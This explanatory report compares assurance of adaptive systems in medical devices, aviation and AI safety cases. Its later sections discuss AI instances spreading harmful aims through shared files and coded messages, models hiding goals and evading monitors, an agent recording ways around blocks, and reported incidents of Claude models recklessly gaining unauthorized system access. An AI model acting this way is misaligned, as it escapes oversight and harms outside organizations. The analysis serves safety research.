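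The comparison with clinicians is reasonable in one respect, since doctors also change with experience and nobody retests them after every patient. But a medical exam is useful only because a doctor who does well on its questions will probably handle related cases well too. Language models may be less consistent, as Liang and colleagues' tests of saved notes suggest.

Covington explains that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device even if it builds the device on another company's model. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to that company's updates to the model. It also suggests that model developers voluntarily file information with the FDA, which device manufacturers could refer to in their applications.

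Comments on the paper were due by October 19, 2026. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments and still plans to develop a policy.

Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorized a generative device. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. Innolitics, however, counts a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as using a large language model. It describes the product as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. The disagreement may be about whether the language model is central enough to make this a generative device. If Innolitics' description is right, the design limits how much the model's context can affect the medical decision.

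### Changes that a developer can list

Developers of language models could use much of this system. They know that they will replace the model, edit the system prompt, connect new tools or search new documents. For each kind of change, they could publish the test and the limits before they see the results.

The maker of the asthma assistant might promise to install a new model only if a test shows, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 0.5% of emergencies. To pass, the model would have to handle about 600 simulated emergencies without a miss. The maker could also keep the old model available as a fallback, as Fibresolve does.

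The maker can't list in advance what patients will say or what the assistant will write down about them. With 10,000 patients, the assistant would have 10,000 different memories, and testing the 600 emergencies with each would take six million conversations. Some of those results would be out of date after the patients' next sessions.

One solution is to limit adaptation to changes that the plan can list. If the assistant can store only allergies, current medicines and a preferred language, it cannot record that a patient dislikes warnings. The plan can then cover the permitted entries, though the assistant will be less tailored to each patient.

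Another option is to ask the regulator to approve the learning process, with evidence from many simulated patient histories like the sandbox runs that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose. That evidence would support a claim about patients on average, but not about every patient's assistant.

### Can monitoring make up for what tests miss?

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterward. According to Innolitics, the monitoring options include repeating the original benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift.

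Innolitics strongly favors this trade. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a device on one group of patients, and that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the question, but monitoring does cover situations that no plan could list.

However, monitoring happens only once patients are already using the device, and reviewing a random sample of conversations can miss rare failures, just as random testing before release can. Monitoring also has to be done well. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be and that vendors don't always ensure their products keep working.

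Test conditions also matter. If the asthma assistant's maker repeats the original benchmark every month with an empty memory, it will get the same reassuring result each time. The maker would have to run the benchmark on copies of memories from real use to find the missing warnings.

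## How does aviation certify systems that adapt in flight?

Engineers have built flight controllers that change their own settings in use. An aircraft that suffers damage or climbs into much thinner air needs different control settings within seconds, whereas an update to a medical device can usually wait until the manufacturer has tested it.

The most important of these settings is the gain, which determines how far the controller moves the aircraft's control surfaces (the movable panels on its wings and tail) to correct an unwanted motion. In thin air the surfaces have little effect, so the gain has to be high. At high speed in thick air, a controller with the same gain would overcorrect and make the aircraft shake. Engineers can fix the gain in advance or, in adaptive flight control, let the controller find it during flight.

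### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, which meant the system was on the verge of instability. It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. Designers didn't need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics precisely, because the controller found the right gain by trial.

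The system flew 65 times. For most of a flight, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed controllers in the other two X-15s. They rated it better in thin air, where it damped unwanted motion earlier during the return to the atmosphere. In a simulator, it let pilots control versions of the aircraft that nobody could fly without it.

But the gain often strayed from its ideal value. Electrical noise and sharp stick movements could push it too low, and slack in the mechanical linkages kept it too high for part of the descent. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a large pitch command could leave no capacity to control roll. NASA describes two flights in which the pilot briefly lost roll control for this reason.

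### What caused the 1967 accident?

On November 15, 1967, the X-15 with adaptive flight control broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014), it remains the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with this kind of control.

The trouble began with an experiment in a pod on the right wing. As NASA (2015) explains, the equipment had flown at lower altitudes without incident, and engineers assumed it would be safe at any altitude. They didn't know its commercial motor contained a high-voltage part. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes.

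In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what followed. Adams reported warning lights for his computer and instruments. Ground controllers, whose own data had become erratic, kept telling him the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin. It came out about half a minute later, but the adaptive controller then drove the tail surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that oscillation began.

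According to NASA, the original accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft drift through some combination of distraction, misreading his display and possibly vertigo, and that the MH-96 then caused the breakup. The later review by Barshi and colleagues puts more weight on the organization and names management's failure to require environmental testing of the experiment as an underlying cause. They also blame the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting Adams to the problem. One instrument on his panel had two modes and no indication of which was active. They still attribute the destruction to the oscillation, and they think Adams would probably have prevented it if he had switched the adaptive system off when he took manual control, as he was supposed to.

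Adaptation didn't start the accident, but it made the aircraft break up as it was recovering. The flight record had given only limited evidence that this wouldn't happen. Even if we treat the 64 earlier flights as independent samples, the 95% upper bound on the chance of losing the aircraft was still about 4.6% per flight. The experiment's record had a similar gap, since its earlier flights had all been at altitudes where the motor didn't arc.

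Better theory could have helped more than extra flights. Engineers who revisited the accident used a classical mathematical technique that predicts when a control system will oscillate. Jeb Orr, one of the engineers, told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed this case. NASA chose a deliberately simple adaptive component for its Space Launch System rocket. A fixed controller provides most of the control, and the adaptive part raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its intended path and lowers it when harmful oscillations appear. Engineers could relate this design to established measures of stability, and in 2013 they tested it on an F/A-18 jet that flew more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories.

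### A neural network on an F-15

In 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 whose controller included neural networks that learned in flight. The networks were meant to help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft. The team simulated damage, for example by locking one of the tail surfaces, and had two pilots rate the aircraft with and without adaptation (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*).

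The ratings were mixed. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), one pilot's rating for quickly lining up on a target with a locked tail surface improved from 5 to 3 with adaptation on. When the other pilot flew in formation with the same failure, adaptation left the rating for fine control at 4 for up-and-down movement but worsened it to 7 for side-to-side movement. The networks also needed time to learn. During one formation flight, the aircraft became noticeably easier to handle after the first 30 seconds.

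The team tested only a small subset of the roughly 450 configurations that the cockpit settings allowed. It tested learning with simulated damage at only one combination of speed and altitude. The research flights had test pilots and a control room, so they show that engineers can fly a learning controller under close supervision. Certifying one for passenger aircraft would require much more evidence.

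### Why ordinary software certification fits badly

The main guidance for certifying aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same guidance as ED-12C. Developers write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, and trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must remove or justify any code that doesn't trace to a requirement. For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

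To see why this is a poor fit for a learning controller, consider the F-15's networks. In Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, the command that a network adds is

U = WᵀB,

where *B* is a list of numbers calculated from sensor readings and control commands, and *W* is the network's weights. A second formula changes *W* continuously during flight, depending on how far the aircraft's response differs from the intended one.

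Developers can write requirements for both formulas and check the arithmetic, and a single test may run every line of the code. NASA's team did test its software against written requirements. But whether a command is safe depends on *W*, which depends on everything that has happened since the network started learning, so nobody can write down its correct value in advance. A proof showed that the weights and the tracking error would stay within bounds, but it could not rule out a bad command from a faulty computer, and the networks ran on a computer with no redundancy.

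A network that learns only before release has a milder version of the problem, because its weights come from data rather than a written requirement. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, existing assurance practices don't cover the parts of machine learning that come from data.

### Run-time assurance

If engineers can't establish in advance that a controller will always behave, they can surround it with simpler parts that they are able to verify. This is run-time assurance. The standards organization ASTM International first published a standard for it in 2017, and ASTM (2021) describes the revised method as an alternative or an addition to assurance at the design stage. It works as follows:

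1. The complex controller, which may contain a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor checks the command, the state of the aircraft, or both.
3. If the aircraft is about to cross a limit, a switch disconnects the complex controller.
4. A verified backup takes over and returns the aircraft to a safe state.

ASTM's examples for the standard include ground collision avoidance, a machine-learning autopilot, and an unmanned aircraft with a neural network that adapts in flight.

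Suppose an aircraft must never go below 15,000 feet. A monitor that waits until it reaches that altitude is too late, because the aircraft is still descending. Let *v* be the rate of descent, *τ* the delay before the backup takes effect, and *a* the upward acceleration that the backup can guarantee. The monitor has to switch when the altitude *h* falls to

h = 15,000 + vτ + v²/(2a).

The second term is the height lost during the delay, and the third is the height lost while the backup stops the descent. With a descent rate of 200 feet per second, a delay of half a second and a guaranteed deceleration of 32 feet per second squared from the backup, the monitor must switch at 15,725 feet. At 400 feet per second, it must switch at 17,700 feet. The calculation also assumes that the descent doesn't get faster during the delay. If the complex controller could push the nose down in that half second,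 engineers have to raise the switching height to allow for the worst it could do.

The F-15 team had this problem with a different limit. Its first monitor returned control to the conventional system whenever the aircraft left a set range of conditions, such as altitudes between 15,000 and 35,000 feet. The engineers then tested a fault in which the network suddenly commanded a large, sustained pitch-up. The monitor disconnected the network at 6 g (six times the force of gravity), but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

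The engineers therefore added a monitor that tracked changes in the network's commands. It let the commands vary freely within a moving window but slowed any command that pushed steadily in one direction. It also stopped the network's learning, and disconnected the network if the push continued. With this monitor, the same fault produced only about 2.3 g. In some simulations, however, the monitor disconnected the network almost as soon as it started, so a monitor that is too sensitive can make the complex controller useless.

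### What the method requires

Run-time assurance works only if the monitor can detect danger early enough and the backup can control the aircraft safely from any state in which it might take over. Both conditions can fail. On the X-15, the electrical fault corrupted the instruments, and Adams had no other reliable source of the same information. An automatic monitor reading those signals might have missed the danger or switched to the backup at the wrong moment.

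The F-15's backup also had limits. Bomben and colleagues excluded more severe tail failures because suddenly returning to the conventional controller would have jolted the aircraft too much. They also wanted an onboard monitor to calculate the loads on the airframe, but the calculation needed more memory than the flight computer had, and they later concluded that it wouldn't have been accurate enough anyway. Instead of monitoring the loads this way, they restricted the operating domain to maneuvers that should keep the worst load within 70% of the design limit, though loads on the ailerons (the wing surfaces that control roll) occasionally reached 84%.

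If the conditions hold, engineers can leave the complex controller unverified. In its slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the aerospace manufacturer Collins Aerospace accepts that a learned component may still behave in surprising ways, as long as the surrounding design keeps that behavior from affecting safety.

### Where regulators stand in 2026

Most current work on aviation rules concerns models that have finished learning. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's concern that adaptation can degrade performance and weaken the original safety profile. *Static vs. Dynamic*, in the newsletter flyingforaliving, reports that under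 the roadmap, assurance for learning AI will stay in a discovery phase for more than three years, which would mean until at least 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along with detailed guidance. Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. It applies only to models that developers freeze before approval, which excludes those that learn in operation. EASA (2026) has since proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to more highly automated systems and to reinforcement learning (training by reward). Comments on the proposal closed on August 12, 2026. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't by itself allow learning in operation, because developers can train a model this way and then freeze it.

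EASA is also turning its guidance into formal rules. The news site Unmanned Airspace reports that the first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

Engineers would still need an accepted method for meeting such rules. SAE International, which sets engineering standards, and EUROCAE have been developing one since 2019, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025. In slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE had listed the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the final version has come out.

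A chatbot with frozen weights and a memory would not fit neatly into either of the FAA's two categories, because the model is learned but the product keeps adapting. The medical definition of "locked" raises a similar problem.

### Does the method carry over to language models?

Run-time assurance applies to language models best when ordinary software can measure the model's actions. For example, an agent that pays invoices might have a spending limit of $10,000 a day. If it has already paid $9,400 and proposes a payment of $800, a simple program can add the two numbers, hold the payment and pass it to a person. The limit works regardless of what the agent has read or saved in its notes, so it can support a claim about every context.

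Checking an agent's payments is easier than monitoring an aircraft in one respect, because the program can delay a payment until the check is finished, while an aircraft keeps moving. The program still has to count payments that are in progress. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could each check the same total and together exceed the limit.

Many harms from language models have no such limit. Sensors can measure how close an aircraft is to the load at which its airframe fails, but no instrument measures how close a conversation is to encouraging self-harm, and a phishing email may look exactly like an honest one. A developer can use a classifier as the monitor, but the classifier is another learned model whose judgments depend on context, as She and colleagues found. Such a monitor can still reduce risk, as Anthropic's classifiers do for weapons questions, but it isn't the simple, verified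 part that run-time assurance requires.

Harm can also build up from steps that each look safe. The F-15's second monitor caught a dangerous trend because the engineers knew which numbers to follow and how fast those numbers could safely change. Nobody has an equivalent set of numbers for an agent that slowly becomes less careful.

The backup is often a problem too. Declining to answer is usually safe when someone asks a chatbot how to make a weapon, but it may be dangerous when a patient describes an emergency to the asthma assistant. That product would need a fixed message telling the patient to call for help. Restarting the same model with an empty memory removes the effect of its notes but leaves the model no better verified than before.

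Developers could also copy the F-15 monitor's instruction to stop learning. After a monitor blocks an agent's action, the software could prevent the agent from saving new notes until a person reviews the session. The agent then couldn't record a way around the block and use it the next day.

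## How do AI safety cases treat behavior that depends on context?

Developers of language models mostly decide for themselves what evidence of safety is enough, whereas makers of medical devices and aircraft have to convince a regulator. Some developers publish their reasoning in risk reports. Many researchers want that reasoning to take the form of a safety case, which other high-risk industries have used for decades.

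### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two, all for a stated setting. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the argument as a bridge from what we know or assume to the claim. A small safety case for the tutoring app might look like this:

| Part | Tutoring app |
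|---|---|
| Setting | School chemistry at enrolled schools, with memory off |
| Claim | Fewer than 0.3% of answers are harmful (95% confidence) |
| Evidence | In a pilot, graders found nothing harmful in 1,000 answers drawn at random |
| Argument | The pilot schools are typical of all enrolled schools, and the graders miss very few harmful answers |

The graders saw answers only from the pilot schools, but the claim covers every enrolled school. The safety case's argument extends the pilot results to the other schools, so it has to account for untested contexts. If a new school uploads unusual course material, the argument may no longer hold, even though the pilot results remain accurate.

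Some AI safety cases support a claim directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to a published template that does this for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

### Early safety cases for AI

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Interest in using them for the most capable AI models grew in 2024, after papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. The UK's AI Security Institute took up the subject the same year, and its researchers wrote templates for particular arguments, including the argument that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks.

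Arguing that a model is unable to do a harmful task avoids much of the problem of context, because no prompt can bring out an ability that the model and its tools lack. But evaluators usually infer inability from failed attempts to elicit the behavior, and a new tool can supply what was missing. The argument also no longer applies once a model can do the harmful task. The developer then has to argue that the model won't do it or that something will stop it, and both arguments depend more on context.

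Clymer and colleagues' safety cases apply to a specific "deployment window" and stop applying when it ends. Feakins and colleagues object that this early work still concentrates on the decision to release a model. They argue that engineers consider an aircraft safe because people made careful decisions throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. They want AI safety cases to cover a system's whole life, from choices about training data to its retirement.

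This would help when a design decision removes a source of variation in context, as when the tutoring company leaves out memory. It helps less with the model itself, since nobody yet knows which training choices make safety behavior less sensitive to context.

Lee and colleagues address what happens after release, when prompts vary and another company may update the model without notice. They propose reusable templates, including one for updating and redeploying a system, and software that automatically adds new test and monitoring results to the safety case. Regulators or auditors would check each case and store the approved versions in a registry.

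Automatic updates keep the evidence in a safety case current, but someone still has to check the argument. If the tutoring company turned on memory but kept testing with empty memories, the software would keep adding good results that no longer represented how pupils used the app.

Some critics doubt that safety cases are worth the effort. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks they harm developers' reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. They accept that a bad one can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

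### How does Anthropic handle untested contexts?

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic used heavily for its own work and released to a small number of customers. It covers six ways the model could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or planting vulnerabilities in code. For each, it examines whether the model would make the attempt and whether it would succeed. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

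The alignment tests found no sign of consistent hidden goals. Anthropic considers three explanations. The model may have no such goals or other dangerous tendencies. It may have them but hide them, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely because the model is poor at keeping secrets and at reasoning without leaving traces. Or the tests may not have included the contexts that bring them out. Anthropic accepts that some of this risk remains, because no assessment can cover every deployment scenario.

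Anthropic argues that its results apply to deployment because the assessment used records of real work from an internal pilot, and that work probably included opportunities for all six kinds of harm. It considers the main remaining danger to be a change in how staff use the model, such as heavy use of new software around it that brings out behavior nobody has seen.

This argument is reasonable for common kinds of work, but weaker for a rare context that also offers a good opportunity to do harm. Anthropic itself calls that combination rare but possible. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely, has also questioned how much to rely on the alignment assessment.

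### Can bad aims spread after release?

The pilot-data argument assumes that a model's aims stay much the same during deployment. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that they might not. The post describes how a model that starts out largely benign could become dangerous:

1. One instance (a running copy of the model) meets an unusual context, such as a very ambitious real-world task, and adopts a harmful long-term aim. This happens too rarely for tests before release to reveal it.
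2. The instance passes the aim on, deliberately or by accident, through text that other instances read. This could be shared code, memory files, system prompts or pages on the internet.
3. Those instances adopt the aim and pass it on in turn.

An instance with a long-term aim has a reason to recruit other instances, so that more of them work toward it. More speculatively, an instance might directly change other instances' behavior by tampering with the servers that run the model.

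A model might develop bad aims only after release. Redwood Research considers this the most plausible way for current models to become consistently hostile to their developers, though still quite unlikely. Such a model would not need to deceive its testers, because it would not yet have those aims during testing. The better-known worry is that a model acquires bad aims in training and hides them, which would require it to deceive its testers repeatedly.

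Getting a model to copy a behavior is easier than changing its aims in a lasting way. The post's real-world example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. That is evidence that an odd trait can spread through public text, but Grok was not secretly pursuing a long-term plan. In Vaid's experiments, described earlier, agents also copied a teammate's cheat, but in the large networks none of them cheated on the next problem.

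A low failure rate in tests might not be enough if sessions can influence each other. Suppose, hypothetically, that one session in a million goes wrong by itself and the model runs ten million sessions, so ten go wrong. If each affected session influences an average of 0.5 others, the spread stops after about 20 sessions in total. If each influences two others, ten more rounds of spread add about 20,000. Tests of separate sessions can estimate the one-in-a-million rate, but not how many others each session influences, which depends on what the model's instances share.

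### What the risk reports say about spread

Section 5.5.3 of Anthropic's April report considers how text that changes one instance's aims could spread to others. The instance could try to pass the text on by editing code, sending internal messages or asking users to post on social media. Monitoring software or employees may read what it writes in each case. Anthropic argues that somebody would probably notice if the text reached hundreds of instances over a few days. An early attempt might also attract attention even if it failed to spread the text.

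Anthropic limits this conclusion to attacks that take days or do reversible damage. It recognizes that instances might use coded language or unmonitored channels, but considers this risk low because recent models struggle to write complex ciphers. On the open internet, where text is monitored less, Anthropic relies partly on the model's limited release and partly on its lack of strategic skill.

Redwood Research largely agrees with the analysis in section 5.5.3 but points out that the report's later conclusions never use it. The overall alignment assessment, for instance, covers the training, the tests and the pilot data but not spread. If the analysis did not hold for a new model, readers could not tell from the report how much the overall rating should change.

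The post compares five companies' documents:

| Document | Overall analysis of the risk of losing control | Spread during deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview risk report | Yes | Yes, in a separate section |
| Meta, Muse Spark report | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 system card | No, but relevant evidence on monitoring | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 system card | No | No |
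| xAI, Grok 4.1 model card | No | No |

Google DeepMind has discussed the related idea of "goal drift" in a general safety paper. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and its February 2026 risk report both contain a section with the same heading as the one Redwood Research praises, so Anthropic also began earlier than the comparison suggests.

Companies have since published newer documents, including the GPT-6 Astra system card, which includes the caveat that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. This caveat also applies to spread, but it does not explain how spread might happen.

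Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* gives a much larger role to misalignment that depends on context. It makes separate claims about how much harm such misalignment would do and whether safeguards would limit that harm. It also lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. The report expands its list of ways to cause harm from six to eight, adding interference with other AI developers and with major governments. It does not add the separate entry for spread between instances that Redwood Research had proposed.

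The August report calls misalignment "pervasive" if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, so that training or evaluation would probably reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it occurs only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that the narrow condition might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has a lot to gain. Misalignment of this kind could be at least as dangerous as the pervasive kind, because it would appear just when the model could do the most damage. Although thezvi accepts that the expected harm is probably still low, he finds the supporting arguments weak because they rely mostly on Anthropic's past experience.

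Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Outsiders have had limited ability to check Anthropic's reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for the nonprofit evaluator METR as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

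### How long will the reassurances last?

One argument for safety is that past deployments showed no such spread. Anthropic uses a broader version of this argument. It would expect to have seen warning signs if earlier models had been pursuing dangerous goals, and it develops new models in similar ways. It gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than usual. Redwood Research adds that better planning, hacking and concealment are what would make spread possible in the first place. A record of safe deployments is therefore least informative about a model that is much better at these things or has just gained a shared memory.

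The cybersecurity incidents show that an unusual context can also make known problems worse. In four tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. They had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found that the models acted recklessly to complete their tasks and tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both problems.

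Current models plan poorly in secret. Redwood Research agrees but expects this to change soon. Much of the August report relies on this weakness. As thezvi notes, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if models were very good at evading oversight. Developers can at least test for these abilities and agree in advance on what result would make them stop relying on the argument. But the argument covers only deliberate spread, and an instance can continue a pattern it has read in a shared file without planning anything.

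**Someone would notice the attempts.** Part of Anthropic's case in April was that a model that tried to cause harm once would probably try several times, giving monitors several chances to catch it. Suppose there are *n* good opportunities and the model independently takes each one with probability *p*. The chance of exactly one attempt is

np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The chance of exactly one attempt is highest when *p* is 1/*n*, where it is about 37% for large *n*. Anthropic concludes that the model is more likely to make either no attempts or at least two than to make exactly one. But if the model makes no attempts, there is nothing to catch. If it makes at least one, the chance that it makes only one is about 58% when *p* is 1/*n* (0.37/0.63 ≈ 0.58).

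The argument is even weaker for rarer behavior. If the model would make only 0.1 attempts on average over the whole deployment, 95% of the deployments with any attempt would have just one. At an average of three attempts, only 16% would have just one. The argument therefore does not cover misbehavior that needs a rare context, though it works for frequent misbehavior. Monitors might still catch a single attempt, and spread between instances could make detection easier, because affected instances would no longer act independently and might make many attempts close together.

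Redwood Research raises another problem with assuming that attempts are independent. A misaligned instance might try only when it sees a good opportunity, so attempts could be concentrated where they are likely to succeed. Catching some early attempts would not show that later ones will fail.

The cybersecurity incidents offer some evidence about whether developers notice incidents in their models' transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four incidents. The scan missed the fourth, which had happened in January, and staff found it only in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious.

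thezvi stresses that Anthropic began looking only after events at OpenAI prompted a review. The incidents took place in tests that an outside partner had built, so they say little about how well Anthropic monitors everyday work. They do show that a company can have a full record of harmful behavior for months before anyone notices it. If bad aims can spread within days, a search months later comes too late.

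### What triggers a new assessment?

Companies can reassess a system on fixed dates or when something changes. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, and its August report describes the situation as of July 15. According to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour alignment review to be done before staff widely use a new model as an agent.

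An assessment can also state its scope in advance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic's first such report, from 2025, covered two Claude models and applied its conclusion to future models within a "specified scope of applicability". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead specifies a four-week assessment window, so readers can tell that it doesn't cover, for example, a memory feature introduced in June.

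The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to treating a change in context as a reason to reassess a model's safety. Companies that sign it agree to update a model's safety report when they have good reason to think their justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The code's examples include additional tools for the model and material changes in how people use it or build it into other systems. A new memory feature could count as either if its effect is large enough.

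California's SB 53 focuses more on the model. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A company could reasonably decide that adding memory or a tool doesn't modify the model, because the weights stay the same. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar.

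None of these rules clearly covers an agent that becomes less careful as its notes accumulate, because the developer hasn't changed anything. Under the European code, the developer would have to act once it had reason to think its safety argument had failed. But it might never find such a reason unless it tested agents that had already accumulated notes. Medical device regulators face the same gap, since their change plans cover modifications by the manufacturer.

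### A claim with an expiry date

A developer can close part of this gap by writing the conditions into the claim. Consider the earlier coding agent, and suppose its developer says: "The agent asks before it runs risky commands." The sentence doesn't say which version it refers to, how much memory the agent has, or how often it may fail. With invented test results, a better version might be:

| Part | Content |
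|---|---|
| Setting | Version 4 of the agent, used by one company's programmers, for up to 50 projects per memory, with no notes shared between copies |
| Claim | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of copies would skip confirmation on more than five of 100 risky test requests |
| Evidence | Evaluators simulated 300 separate histories of 50 projects each, and no copy exceeded this limit |
| Argument | A sample of the company's real sessions shows similar projects, users and risky requests |
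| Limits | The claim doesn't cover attackers who plant notes, other customers, or new kinds of project |
| Expiry | The claim lapses after six months, or earlier if the model, system prompt, tools or memory software changes, if copies start sharing notes, or if a real copy exceeds the limit |

The condition about shared notes matters because 300 separate histories can't show whether a bad habit passes from one copy to another. If the company's agents all wrote to the same file, evaluators would have to simulate whole teams and count each team as one history. With teams of ten, they would need 3,000 simulated agents instead of 300 to reach the same confidence.

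Ordinary software can stop an agent from starting a 51st project with the same memory, and it can withdraw approval when someone connects a new tool. But a person has to keep comparing real sessions with the simulated ones to notice a new kind of project.
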